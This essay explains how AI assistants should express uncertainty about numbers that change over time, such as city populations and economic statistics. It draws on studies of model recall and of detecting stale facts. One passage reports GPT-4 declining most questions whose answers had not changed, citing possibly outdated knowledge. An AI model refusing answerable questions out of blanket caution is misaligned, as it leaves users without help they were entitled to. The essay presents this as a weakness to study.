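# How AI assistants should express uncertainty about numbers that change over time

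## Numbers that change with time, and what a range says about them

The question "What is the population of New York City?" has a correct answer only as of a particular date, because births, deaths and moves change the number every day. Prices, unemployment rates and most official statistics also change over time. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can look up these numbers if they have a search tool, but they often answer from memory. The language model inside an assistant learns from text that stops at some date, and it learns nothing later unless its developer trains it again. An assistant that answers from memory therefore gives a number that was current months or years ago, often without indicating its age.

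### One question and its dates

Suppose a user asks in early December 2026 how many people live in New York, and the assistant replies "8,478,072". That number comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Population Growth Reported Across Cities and Towns in All U.S. Regions* (2025), a press release of 15 May 2025, and it describes the city on 1 July 2024. That day is the *reference date*, the date or period that a number describes. The *query date* is the day on which the user asks. The *age* of the value is the time between its reference date and the date the user asks about. Here the user is asking about the query date itself, so the value is 29 months old. If the user had asked how many people lived in New York in mid-2024, the same number would have had an age of zero.

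The Census Bureau took the first ten and a half of the 29 months to produce and publish the estimate. About eight more passed before the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives that date as January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. The remaining ten months have passed since then. An assistant that warned only "my information runs to January 2026" would therefore understate the age of its figure by about a year and a half.

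Cutoffs are also less sharp than a single date suggests. Anthropic's *Models overview* distinguishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, from a "training data cutoff", which can be months later. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, these are August 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists a cutoff of 18 May 2026 for the company's most capable model. The Census Bureau had published its next set of city figures only four days earlier, so other websites had almost no time to repeat them before the cutoff.

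Even a perfectly current assistant would not have had a figure for December 2026. The newest city estimates available then, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Population Growth Holds Steady in Midsized Cities Amid Widespread Slowdown* (2026), were for 1 July 2025. Some of a figure's age comes from the statistics themselves, and developers can't remove it through training.

### Four sources of error

The simplest mistake is a *memory error*, in which the model recalls the figure incorrectly, for example by swapping two digits or attaching a real number to the wrong date. NYC Department of City Planning's *New York City's Population Estimates and Trends* (2026) gives the city's 2020 census count as 8,804,190. An assistant that gave this as the figure for July 2024 would have been about 326,000 above the official estimate, even on the day that estimate came out.

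*Drift* is the change in the true value since the number was measured. The Census Bureau put the population of Austin, Texas, at 993,588 in July 2024. By July 2025 it had passed one million. An assistant relying on the older number would wrongly tell a user that Austin has fewer than a million residents, even if it remembered that number perfectly.

The published figure also contains error. Nobody counts the population of an American city between censuses. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Updates to the Data and Methodology Used to Produce Population Estimates* (2026), statisticians start from the last census, add births, subtract deaths and allow for migration. Final birth and death records run two years behind, so part of each estimate is a projection from older data. Every year the Bureau publishes a new series, called a *vintage*, that adds one year and re-estimates all the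 earlier ones back to the census. Each vintage replaces the one before it.

New York shows how much this can matter. The older figures below come from the City of New York's *Current Population Estimates* (2025), and the newer ones from the NYC Department of City Planning.

| Reference date | Vintage 2024 | Vintage 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2022 | 8,356,000 | 8,363,000 |
| 1 July 2023 | 8,391,000 | 8,434,000 |
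| 1 July 2024 | 8,478,000 | 8,597,000 |
| 1 July 2025 | – | 8,585,000 |

A difference along a row is revision, and a difference down a column is drift as the U.S. Census Bureau measured it at the time. The Bureau raised its figure for July 2024 by about 119,000, mostly because it had underestimated immigration, while over the following year the population fell by 12,196. The revision was nearly ten times as large as the drift and went the other way. Subtracting the old figure for 2024 from the new figure for 2025 therefore gives a gain of 106,557 people in a year when the city shrank, which is why the Bureau tells users to compare years only within one vintage. The Bureau had made larger revisions before. A year earlier it raised the July 2023 figure by 133,000, and in its 2018 vintage it cut the 2017 population by 184,000.

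Economic statistics also change after publication. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, the first release of US employment data for September 2017 showed a loss of 33,000 jobs. Later releases showed a gain of as many as 38,000.

Revisions reveal only part of this error. In a column for VoxEU, the economist Charles Manski separates "transitory" uncertainty, which shrinks as late data arrive, from "permanent" uncertainty, which comes from data that never arrive. In the survey behind US household income statistics, between 41 and 47% of the households interviewed from 2002 to 2012 gave incomplete answers about income. The Census Bureau fills such gaps with answers from similar households, and later revisions will not show how accurate those guesses were. Manski objects that agencies still publish single numbers and seldom quantify the error in them. Press releases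 in a model's training data therefore give the number far more often than any measure of its uncertainty.

The last source of error is an *open definition*. "This city" may mean the municipality or the whole metropolitan area, and "the price of petrol" may mean today's price at one station or last month's national average. In November 2025, UN DESA (2025), the United Nations' department for economic and social affairs, ranked Jakarta as the world's most populous city, with nearly 42 million residents, and Tokyo third, with 33 million. Axios' *This "megacity" has overtaken Tokyo to become the world's largest city* (2025) notes that Tokyo was first and Jakarta 33rd in the previous edition, from 2018. The shift came mainly from a change in definition, since births and migration can hardly lift a city 32 places in seven years. Earlier editions relied on each country's own definition of a city,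 according to ArchDaily's *Jakarta Becomes the World’s Most Populous City, According to New UN Data*. The new one applies the same thresholds of population and density everywhere.

JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, calls this "definitional uncertainty" and describes it as the practical minimum uncertainty in any measurement of a given quantity. Better memory and fresher data cannot reduce it, but the user can by asking a more exact question, and the assistant can by naming the definition it used.

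### What a 90% range claims

The reply "8,478,072" is a *point answer*: it gives one number without indicating how far off it may be. A *range* gives a lower and an upper bound, with a *stated level*, the probability that the true value lies between them. "Between 8.3 and 8.7 million, with 90% probability" is a range with a stated level of 90%. The formal term for such a range is "coverage interval", and JCGM calls the stated level the *coverage probability*. JCGM advises against calling the range a confidence interval, which is a related idea from the statistics of sampling. The range need not be symmetric around the best guess. For a city that has grown every year for a decade, a sensible range based on an old figure extends further up than down.

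A single answer can't confirm or refute a stated 90% level, since the population of New York either lies between 8.3 and 8.7 million or it does not. The 90% means that about nine in ten ranges the assistant produces in the same way should contain the true value. UK Data Service's *95% confidence interval* describes a parallel idea for surveys: if researchers sampled the same population many times and calculated an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. An assistant's ranges are checked across many questions instead of many samples. If it gives 90% ranges for 200 questions about dated numbers, about 180 of them should contain the true value. The share that do is the *coverage*. If only 130 do, coverage is 65% and the assistant is *overconfident*, meaning that its coverage is below the stated level. If all 200 do, the ranges are probably wider than they need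 to be.

If each of 200 ranges has a 90% chance of success and the misses are independent, the expected number of successes is 180, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2, so chance alone could easily produce any result from 172 to 188. But independence is a generous assumption, because a change in how the Census Bureau estimates migration can move the figures for many cities in the same release, and their ranges may then fail together.

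Measuring coverage also requires a true value, but nobody knows the true population of a city, so a tester has to use a published figure instead. Suppose an assistant gave a range of 8.45 to 8.55 million for New York in July 2024. That range contains the Vintage 2024 estimate of 8,478,072 but not the Vintage 2025 estimate of 8,596,825 for the same date. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the tester also says which vintage they used.

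High coverage is easy to get. An assistant could say that New York has between one million and 100 million inhabitants and be right, but the same range is also right for Austin, Tokyo and Jakarta, so the user has learned almost nothing. An assistant could even hit 90% exactly without knowing anything, by giving an absurdly wide range for nine questions out of ten and an impossible one for the tenth.

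Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that a forecast should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, and a range is sharp if it is narrow. Calibration comes first because a narrow range has no value if its stated probability is wrong. Among calibrated ranges, the narrowest is best. The interval score measures both qualities in one number by adding the width of a range to a penalty for missing the true value. How narrow a range needs to be depends on the user. A range of 7 to 10 million for New York's population is enough to show that the city is larger than Los Angeles, which has 3.9 million people, but it is too wide to help an official decide how many school places New York needs.

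### Fixed, slow and fast numbers

How much less accurate a value becomes with age depends on how fast the quantity changes. The height of a finished building is fixed for practical purposes, so a value from ten years ago is as good as one from yesterday. An assistant may still misremember the height, or the question may not specify whether to measure to the roof or to the tip of the antenna. But neither problem grows as the value ages, so there is no reason to widen the range over time.

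A share price is at the other extreme. It can change from second to second while the market is open, but the record of it is almost perfect because closing prices are recorded, not estimated. Nearly all the error in an accurately remembered old share price is therefore drift. After some months, the drift may be so large that the old price is a poor guide to the new one, and a range wide enough to allow for it may be too wide to use.

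Populations change, but slowly. Arbesman coined the word "mesofacts" for such facts in *Warning your reality is out of date*, an essay first published in the Boston Globe in 2010. People learn them once, often at school, and go on treating them as fixed. The share of the world's people who used mobile phones rose from 4% in 1997 to nearly 50% in 2007, so a figure from an old magazine would have been badly wrong. The essay's own figure for the world's population, about 6.8 billion, is now out of date too, as the UN DESA figure was 8.2 billion by November 2025. A range for such a number should widen as the figure ages, and one way to calculate by how much is to use past changes.

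The kind of number is only a rough guide to how fast it changes. Celina, a suburb of Dallas, grew by 24.6% between July 2024 and July 2025, faster than any other American city of 20,000 people or more. New York shrank by 0.14%, although it lost almost as many people (12,196) as Celina gained (12,710). Between one vintage of its estimates and the next, the U.S. Census Bureau revised Celina's figure for July 2024 by 56 people and New York's by nearly 119,000. For these two vintages, a range based on the old figure would have had to allow mainly for population change in Celina and mainly for revision in New York, even though a user would ask the same question about either city.

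## How accurately models remember dated numbers

Assistants often misremember old figures, a source of error that the comparison between Celina and New York left out. Researchers have measured these errors by asking models, without a search tool, for numbers whose true values the researchers already knew. The results vary widely by statistic and by country.

### Many values for one question

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. According to *TiMoE* (2025), a proposal to train separate models on separate periods, developers usually mix text from all periods. The mixed text contains many values for the population of New York, some for different years and others for the same day in different vintages. A sentence like "New York, a city of 8.4 million" gives neither a date nor a vintage, so a model can't use it to connect the number with either.

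Some statistics are revised far more often than others. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of US economic data, reports an average of 1.9 revisions to each unemployment figure, 5.0 to each inflation figure and 10.3 to each real GDP figure. The inflation revisions were very small, but the GDP revisions were large. Growth in a single quarter can have about eleven official values, and newspapers mostly report the first.

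A model's wrong answer is often the correct number for another date or place. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the July 2025 income limits of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The 153 questions covered three limits in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and each model answered every question twice. Depending on the model, 48 to 68% of the answers about pregnant women and infants were correct, but only 21 to 28% of those about parents.

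The limit for parents changes most often. Where a state sets it in dollars, its value as a percentage of the federal poverty level changes every year. The models' most common mistake was to give an earlier year's figure. For Oklahoma, Claude answered 41%, the state's limit in 2018. The models also confused states. In 10 cases for Claude and 25 for GPT, both attempts gave the current limit of the same wrong state. These errors can be large, because the other state's limit may be far from the correct one.

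### Good recall of unemployment, poor recall of growth

*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a study from the US Federal Reserve Board, measures how large such errors are for economic statistics. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model with a knowledge cutoff of April 2024, for the fully revised value of four US series in each quarter back to the 1940s. Because the same prompt could produce different numbers, they asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. A user who asks once should therefore expect somewhat larger errors than the ones below. In early trials the model often gave a range or no answer, so the researchers told it always to give a single number. The study therefore measures only point answers.

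The table shows the root mean squared error in percentage points. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count heavily.

| Decade | Unemployment rate | Consumer price inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

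The model's unemployment figures for the 2010s were typically within 0.1 percentage points of the actual values. Its GDP growth figures were off by about one percentage point, a large error for a number that was mostly between 0 and 5% in that decade. The model followed the broad course of booms and recessions but missed many quarterly swings. Unemployment has few such swings, so even a roughly remembered figure tends to be close.

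The larger errors for older decades have at least two possible causes. Less text about the 1950s may be available for training, and the economy was also more volatile then. Crane and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference to the training data.

Recall also got worse towards the knowledge cutoff. For most of the four series, the error roughly doubled over the year before the cutoff, although this is based on only a few quarters of data. News articles mention a statistic as soon as it appears, but books and academic papers discuss it months or years later, so a model sees relatively little text about the last quarters before its cutoff, which matter most to someone who wants a current number.

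### Blending across vintages and periods

Part of the model's error in recalling GDP growth comes from blending the first published figures with the revised ones. Crane and colleagues asked the model for the fully revised figures and, separately, for the figures as first published. They calculated which weighted average of the two official figures best matched its answers for 1980 to 2019. The best match was 0.59 revised and 0.41 first published when they asked for the revised figures, and 0.66 first published and 0.34 revised when they asked for the first published ones.

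Suppose the government first reported growth of 2.0% for some quarter and later revised it to 3.0%. With these weights, the model's answer would be

- 0.41 × 2.0 + 0.59 × 3.0 = 2.6% if the user wants the revised figure
- 0.66 × 2.0 + 0.34 × 3.0 = 2.3% if the user wants the first figure.

Both answers lie between the two published values. However, the weights describe an average tendency, and the model's answers typically missed the weighted average by about 1.4 points, so mixing vintages explains only some of the error.

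The model may also blend neighbouring periods. Its GDP growth figures were much smoother than the official ones, as they would be if it averaged each quarter with those around it. If growth was 1%, 4% and 1% in three successive quarters, such an average would give 2% for the middle one.

Crane and colleagues tested whether later quarters affected the model's answers, using a prompt that told it to ignore later data. They compared the model's error for each quarter with the surprise in the next quarter, meaning actual growth minus what professional forecasters had expected. If those forecasts were efficient, nobody could have predicted the surprise, so it should be unrelated to the model's error for the quarter before. But in the data for 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, each point of surprise went with an answer about 0.16 points higher. For example, if forecasters had expected 2% growth in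 the next quarter and it came in at 4%, the model's figure for the current quarter would be about 0.3 points higher than otherwise. The relationship appears only after adjusting for the forecast and for current and past growth, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

Both kinds of blending pull unusual values towards more ordinary ones. Ranges centred on blended answers would therefore tend to miss the worst quarter of a recession more often than a typical quarter, even if their overall coverage were right.

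### Why another study found better recall

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found much smaller errors. It tested GPT-4o, which has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, on US data from January 1990 to September 2023. The model's average error was 0.03 percentage points for the unemployment rate, 0.04 for inflation and 0.15 for GDP growth. Its answers for the monthly change in the number of jobs were off by 66% on average over the whole period, but the average error for the last ten years rounded to zero, so the model had in effect memorised the published figures for those years.

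Several differences between the studies could explain the gap:

- **The model.** When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave the same test to Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the average error for GDP growth was 0.48 points, about three times that of GPT-4o.
- **The figure they asked for.** They wanted the earliest estimate of GDP growth, which is the one in most news reports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did better on that question in the Federal Reserve study, with an error of 0.55 points for the 2010s instead of 1.07. For unemployment and inflation, they asked for the monthly rates that newspapers print, while Crane and colleagues asked for quarterly figures.
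- **The measure of error.** They averaged the absolute errors without squaring them. Errors of 0, 0, 0 and 2 points have an average of 0.5 but a root mean squared error of 1.0.
- **The prompt.** They asked for the number directly, whereas Crane and colleagues told the model to reason step by step first.

Neither study isolates these causes. Crane and colleagues, who knew of the higher estimates, suggest that the model or the prompt may explain the difference. So the recall error measured for one model and prompt is a weak guide to the error for another model or prompt.

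Good recall ends at the knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o's average error on the unemployment rate rose from 0.03 percentage points before the cutoff to 0.26 in the 17 months after it, and its error on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose from 0.6% to 17%. The prompt for those 17 months falsely stated that the model's training data ran to December 2025.

Recall also varied between economies. GPT-4o's average error for inflation was 0.06 points for the euro area, 0.24 for Japan, 0.36 for the UK and 0.58 for China. For unemployment, the error was larger for the euro area (0.24 points) than for China (0.07), so an assistant can't use one margin of error per country. Errors in recalled share prices were larger for smaller companies. Over the last ten years before the cutoff, they averaged 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest fifth.

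### Countries that models know less about

All of these economies are large and widely written about. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) covers Nigeria, which is written about far less. Native speakers of four Nigerian languages wrote 100 questions about demographic and health statistics, such as the national fertility rate. The researchers asked eight models each question about Nigeria, the UK and the US, in those four languages and in English. This design separates wrong answers that occur because a model handles the language badly from those that occur because it doesn't know the number.

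Missing knowledge mattered more than language. In English, the eight models averaged 20% accuracy on questions about Nigeria, 49% on the UK and 50% on the US. The three strongest, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, reached 66 to 79% on the UK and the US, but no model exceeded 31% on Nigeria in any language. Letting the models answer in English when the questions were in a Nigerian language changed average accuracy by less than two percentage points.

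The Nigerian score depends heavily on one 2024 survey report, which is the source of 81 of the 100 answers. But a broader test gave a similar result. Afolabi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on 6,689 questions in English about all 54 African countries. It answered 98% of the politics questions and 96% of the culture questions correctly, but only 26% of the statistics questions. A user who had checked the model on capitals and presidents would trust its figures for birth rates or income far too much.

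WorldBench, a 2024 benchmark that Afolabi and colleagues cite, had already found differences in accuracy between countries, using the same questions about World Bank indicators for many countries. These differences fit a broader pattern that *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports for references to academic literature: models recall more if they are larger and if the topic appears more often in their training data.

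For Africa, Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the format of the data causes the errors. The figures are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, while training data are mostly prose. The researchers doubt that the age of the numbers matters, because the models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census than on the 2024 survey. However, only three of the questions draw on that census. Numbers also seem to be hard for models in general. The researchers cite LocalBench, a test about US counties in which models answered 57% of narrative questions correctly but less than 16% of numerical ones.

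These percentages measure how often a model is right, but not how far off its wrong answers are. Claude Opus 5, one of the models in the test, graded every answer as correct or incorrect. It accepted small rounding differences, such as 89% for 88.9%, and rejected everything else, including refusals. If a country's fertility rate is 4.8 children per woman, then 4.5, 9 and "I don't know" are all marked incorrect. A range of 4 to 5 around the answer 4.5 would contain the true value, but a range around 9 would have to be enormous to do so. The score for Africa could be 26% whether most of the wrong answers are off by 5% or by half. Fairly narrow ranges would be enough in the first case, but hardly any useful range would contain the true value in the second.

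### One margin does not fit all

The Federal Reserve study reports the size of the errors, so we can calculate the effect of adding a margin of one percentage point on either side of every economic figure an assistant remembers. The table uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors for the 2010s and assumes that they follow a bell curve around zero, so 90% of them are smaller than 1.645 times the root mean squared error.

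| Series | Coverage of a range of ±1 point | Margin needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | almost 100% | ±0.1 points |
| Consumer price inflation | almost 100% | ±0.2 points |
| GDP growth | 65% | ±1.8 points |
| Industrial production growth | 30% | ±4.3 points |

The same margin would be about nine times too wide for unemployment and less than a quarter as wide as needed for industrial production. Coverage would average about 74% across the four series, but that average would not describe any of them well.

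A separate margin for each series would be better, but it would still need to vary by country and date. GPT-4o's average error for inflation was 14 times as large for China as for the US. Margins based on the 2010s would also be too narrow for the last year before a model's cutoff, because errors roughly doubled over that year. Errors probably don't follow a bell curve closely either, since a model that gives the figure for the wrong state or year can miss by any amount. All these margins cover only errors in remembering the old value, not how much the number has changed since then.

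## Whether models can tell that a number is out of date

An accurately remembered number still misleads the user if the assistant presents it as current. To avoid this, the assistant has to work out today's date, what date the remembered figure describes, and whether that kind of figure changes much between the two dates. Researchers have tested all three judgements, though mostly with questions about people and companies rather than numbers.

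### What year the model takes it to be

Unless the developer or the user states the date, a language model can only infer it from its training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of what models infer. In the first, the researchers ask the model for the current year in ten different wordings. In the second, they give it the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and check whether it is more likely to continue in the past tense ("was") or in the present or future ("is", "will"). The current year implied by the model's choice of tense is the earliest year for which the past tense is no longer more likely.

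Across 13 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, this grammatical year was on average about ten months from the end of the training data. Asking base models directly what year it was worked badly. One version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave years that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the question. After further training on example conversations, it always answered 2023, the most common year in those conversations. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the conversations, its answer became 2223.

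If no one tells an assistant the date, it will tend to place the present near the end of its training data and treat its newest figures as current. By December 2026, a model with a January 2026 cutoff would be off by almost a year.

Developers can prevent this mistake by stating the date in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with 351 different years between 1900 and 2250. An OLMo 2 model that had seen such a line during training named the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. Newer models from other developers also had this gap, though its size varied. Two mid-sized Qwen 3.5 models always named the stated year but almost never adjusted their tenses, while the largest one tested adjusted them for 53% of the years. Editing the weights of an OLMo 2 model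 didn't help either, because the edits that changed its tenses still left it naming 2022 or 2023 as the current year.

The figure of 1.7% probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary use, since no assistant has to answer as if the year were 1900 or 2250. Van Adrichem and colleagues give separate results for eight of the years, and the model passed both tests only for 2029, the only one of the eight less than a decade after its cutoff. The tests also measured verb tenses rather than remembered figures. Nobody has shown that a model that gives the year as 2026 but writes as if it were 2023 also treats old population figures as current. Still, the results mean that an assistant can state the date correctly without taking it into account in the rest of its answer.

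### How old the remembered value is

Calculating the age of a number requires both today's date and the date the number refers to. Training text often leaves out the second date. The training cutoff isn't a reliable substitute, because models often give an older answer than the newest one in their training data.

The evidence comes from evolveQA, a benchmark that Nakshatri and colleagues published in 2025. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that evolveQA's questions are drawn from dated updates by the cloud services AWS and Azure and by the World Health Organization, and that models must answer without seeing the documents. Each update replaces an earlier value, so a wrong answer can be recognised as outdated. According to *ViAdminShift* (2026), a related benchmark on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, the main result was that models often picked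 the current answer in a multiple-choice question but gave an outdated one when they had to write the answer themselves. The models had apparently learned the newer fact even when they gave the older one. Users of an assistant nearly always ask questions that require a written answer.

Even when a model gives the current answer, it may be wrong about when that answer became correct. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TDBench, a benchmark that measures this. It starts from a database in which every row has a start date and an end date, such as a list of national leaders and their terms. A rule specifies which columns determine which others. For example, a country and a role determine one name at any given time. A program uses the rule to write a database query with a condition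 on time, such as "the president whose term ended exactly four months before 1 May 2019", and GPT-4o turns the query into an English question. The answer comes from the database, so updating the rows updates the benchmark. In a manual check of 130 questions, 91.5% matched their query.

For questions about the present, eight models from OpenAI, Meta and other developers were instructed to give both the answer and the month and year it became true. On questions based on Wikipedia data, an average of 56.9% of answers were correct, but only 35.2% were both correct and correctly dated. The gap was larger for questions about laws on same-sex relationships, where 83.5% of answers were correct and 40.7% were also correctly dated. Those questions are only about whether something is legal, so a model has a good chance of guessing the answer.

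The same weakness would do more harm with a statistic. If an assistant gives the Census Bureau's July 2024 figure for New York and adds "as of July 2025", the user has no reason to doubt such an explicit date and will think the figure is a year more recent than it is. TDBench doesn't test this directly, because its dates record when a fact became true, not the date a statistic describes.

### An old truth or an invention

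*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) aims to distinguish two ways an outdated answer can arise. In *stale recall*, the model gives an answer that used to be true. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach. In *confabulation*, the model gives an answer that was never true, such as the name of someone who never coached the club. The difference matters when giving a range, because someone who knows that a figure was correct in 2024 can set a range around it that allows for change since then, while an invented figure provides no starting point.

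The researchers wrote 3,511 questions about who headed a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year. They gave the questions to six fairly small open models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, then looked for a signal of which facts had changed since the cutoff.

Measures of a model's own uncertainty, such as how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words or how much its answers vary when it answers the same question ten times, failed to show which facts had changed. The researchers scored each measure by how often it ranked a randomly chosen changed fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. The existing measures averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. A filter that withheld the most uncertain answers would have let through 55% of the outdated answers, and in 31% of outdated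 answers the model was more confident than in its typical correct answer. This makes sense, because the model learned the old fact from text in which it was true and retrieves it the same way as any other fact.

A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations while it answers, did much better. Elbadry and colleagues trained one for each model on facts they had labelled as changed or unchanged, then tested it on other facts. The probes scored between 0.83 and 0.95. Separate probes distinguished stale recall from confabulation, with scores of 0.89 to 0.99.

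A model can't contain a record of a change that happened after its training. Further experiments suggest that the probe instead picks up how strongly other possible answers competed with the one the model gave, and this competition might be stronger for posts that change hands often. The models hardly use the signal, whatever it is. Removing it from Llama 2's activations changed none of 300 answers. A developer with access to the activations could use a probe to decide when the assistant should search or add a warning, but a user who sees only the text of the answer can't use one.

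Nobody has shown that a probe of this kind works for numbers, and the method would need two changes first. The label "changed since the cutoff" is useful for prime ministers, because some have changed and others have not, but nearly every population or price has changed, so the probe would have to predict the size of the change. The test would also need a different way to tell outdated answers from invented ones. If a model blends the first published growth figure with the revised one, its answer matches neither. A test that checks answers against a list of past values would count the blend as invented, even though it is closer to the revised figure than the first figure is.

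### How long a fact lasts

Finally, the model must judge whether this kind of fact changes within the time that has passed. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) introduced fact duration prediction, the task of predicting how long a fact will stay true. Zhang and Choi trained small language models on facts with known start and end dates, and used the predictions to lower the confidence of a question-answering system.

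The rule is simple. Let *m* be the time since the system's training and *d* the duration of the fact. One version predicts a single duration and sets the confidence to zero once *m* reaches *d*. The other version predicts a probability for each of 13 durations and multiplies:

adjusted confidence = original confidence × probability that *d* is at least *m*

Suppose a system is 80% confident in an answer, its training ended three years ago, and the duration model gives the fact a 60% chance of lasting at least three years. The adjusted confidence is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%.

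Zhang and Choi tested this on 322 questions by taking systems trained on answers from 2018 and grading them against the correct answers from 2021. Just under half of the answers had changed in those three years. The table shows the calibration error, the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy. T5 answers from memory, and DPR searches a copy of Wikipedia from 2018.

| Adjustment of confidence | T5 | DPR |
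|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| The same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Reduction by predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Zero confidence for answers that had in fact changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

The prediction helped both systems, and for T5 it helped almost as much as perfect knowledge of the changes would have. But much of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall. For DPR, lowering the confidence of every answer by the same amount achieved nearly 90% of the gain, so predicting which facts were short-lived added little.

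Blanket caution, however, also leads a model to decline questions whose answers haven't changed. Zhang and Choi also put the questions to GPT-4, which often declined to answer because its knowledge might be out of date. It did so for 95% of the questions whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers had not. Predicting how long an answer will stay true can make caution more selective. When Zhang and Choi used these predictions to decide whether to search a newer copy of Wikipedia, they searched for fewer than half of the questions and got slightly more correct answers than by always searching.

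Their rule counts time only from the system's training cutoff and ignores how long the fact had already been true. If coaches typically last five years, one who had already served four by the cutoff is more likely to leave soon than one who had just arrived. For statistics, the rule always understates the figure's age, because the reference date is always earlier than the cutoff. In the New York example, it would leave out the year and a half before the cutoff, which is more than half of the figure's age.

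RecencyQA, a dataset from *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026), labels questions rather than single facts. Each of its 4,031 questions is labelled with the expected time until the answer changes, in twelve classes from "within an hour" to "never". Some questions have more than one label because the speed of change can depend on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table may change within hours during the Games and then not for years. Another of the paper's examples is US inflation, which may need closer attention when the economy is unstable.

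The researchers tested six open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The best, Gemma 3, chose the right class for 52% of the questions and was at most one class off for 79%. When it was given the same question in two situations that called for different classes, it got both right only 14.8% of the time. Some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable answers, because another language model, Llama 3.3, produced the labels, and these matched the majority view of human annotators for 76% of the 240 questions checked. The test also included none of the leading proprietary models. The results do show that the tested models could roughly estimate how quickly answers change but seldom adjusted their estimates to the situation.

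### Names change at once, numbers drift

Most benchmarks on time-sensitive facts test facts that change all at once, such as who is prime minister, and grade answers as right or wrong. A population figure is slightly wrong from the start and usually becomes less accurate gradually. By July 2025, the Census Bureau's original estimates for July 2024 were about 1% too low for New York and about 20% too low for Celina, a fast-growing suburb of Dallas, but an exact-match test would simply mark both as wrong.

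The answers in these datasets show how little they can reveal about numbers:

| Test | Questions | What a model has to give | Numerical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbadry and colleagues | 3,511 | An office-holder, coach, chair or owner | None |
| TDBench, by Kim and colleagues | 9,231 | A name, team, legal status or similar | None |
| RecencyQA, by Piryani and colleagues | 4,031 | One of twelve time classes | None |
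| TIDE, by Sobhani and colleagues | 3,050 | A customs rule, rate, code, date or explanation | Some, but no count |

None of the four contains a question that calls for a range. TDBench includes data on carbon taxes, but its questions are about whether a country's tax is in force, not how high it is. Some of the questions in RecencyQA are about numbers, such as the European Central Bank's interest rate, but the models predict only when the answer will change. *It's High Time*, a survey by Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), compares 28 datasets for questions that involve time. The answer types it lists include extracted text, free text and multiple choice, but no ranges. Most of the datasets are also fixed snapshots, so their answers go out of date.

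Time classes are a poor substitute for ranges even if a model predicts them perfectly. New York and Celina both get a new estimate every year, so both would belong in the class "within a year". An assistant that relied on the class alone would attach the same warning to both old figures, although Celina's is much further off. To set a range, the assistant also needs to know how much the figure typically changes.

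Some numbers, such as a central bank's interest rate, a minimum wage or a customs duty, stay the same until someone decides to change them, much as office-holders stay in their posts until they are replaced. Zhang and Choi's rule fits these numbers well, and the most useful answer may be a probability that the old value still applies. An assistant might say that the interest rate was 5% at its training cutoff and that there is a 60% chance it still is. A range of 4 to 6% would not show how likely the rate is to be unchanged.

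TIDE tests whether models can find the customs rule that applied on a given date. Sobhani and colleagues built it from 644 documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025, many of which set or replace duty rates. The nine models they tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the best average accuracy was 68.5%. Although duty rates stay fixed for years, the best result was only 26.7% when models had to notice that a version of a rule in the prompt did not apply on the date asked about.

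The most direct evidence on numbers that change over time comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT to forecast US inflation before anyone knew the outcome, and found the forecasts "largely inaccurate and stale". The study didn't test questions about the present, but these are similar, because an assistant that gives the current inflation rate from memory is in effect forecasting from its training cutoff.

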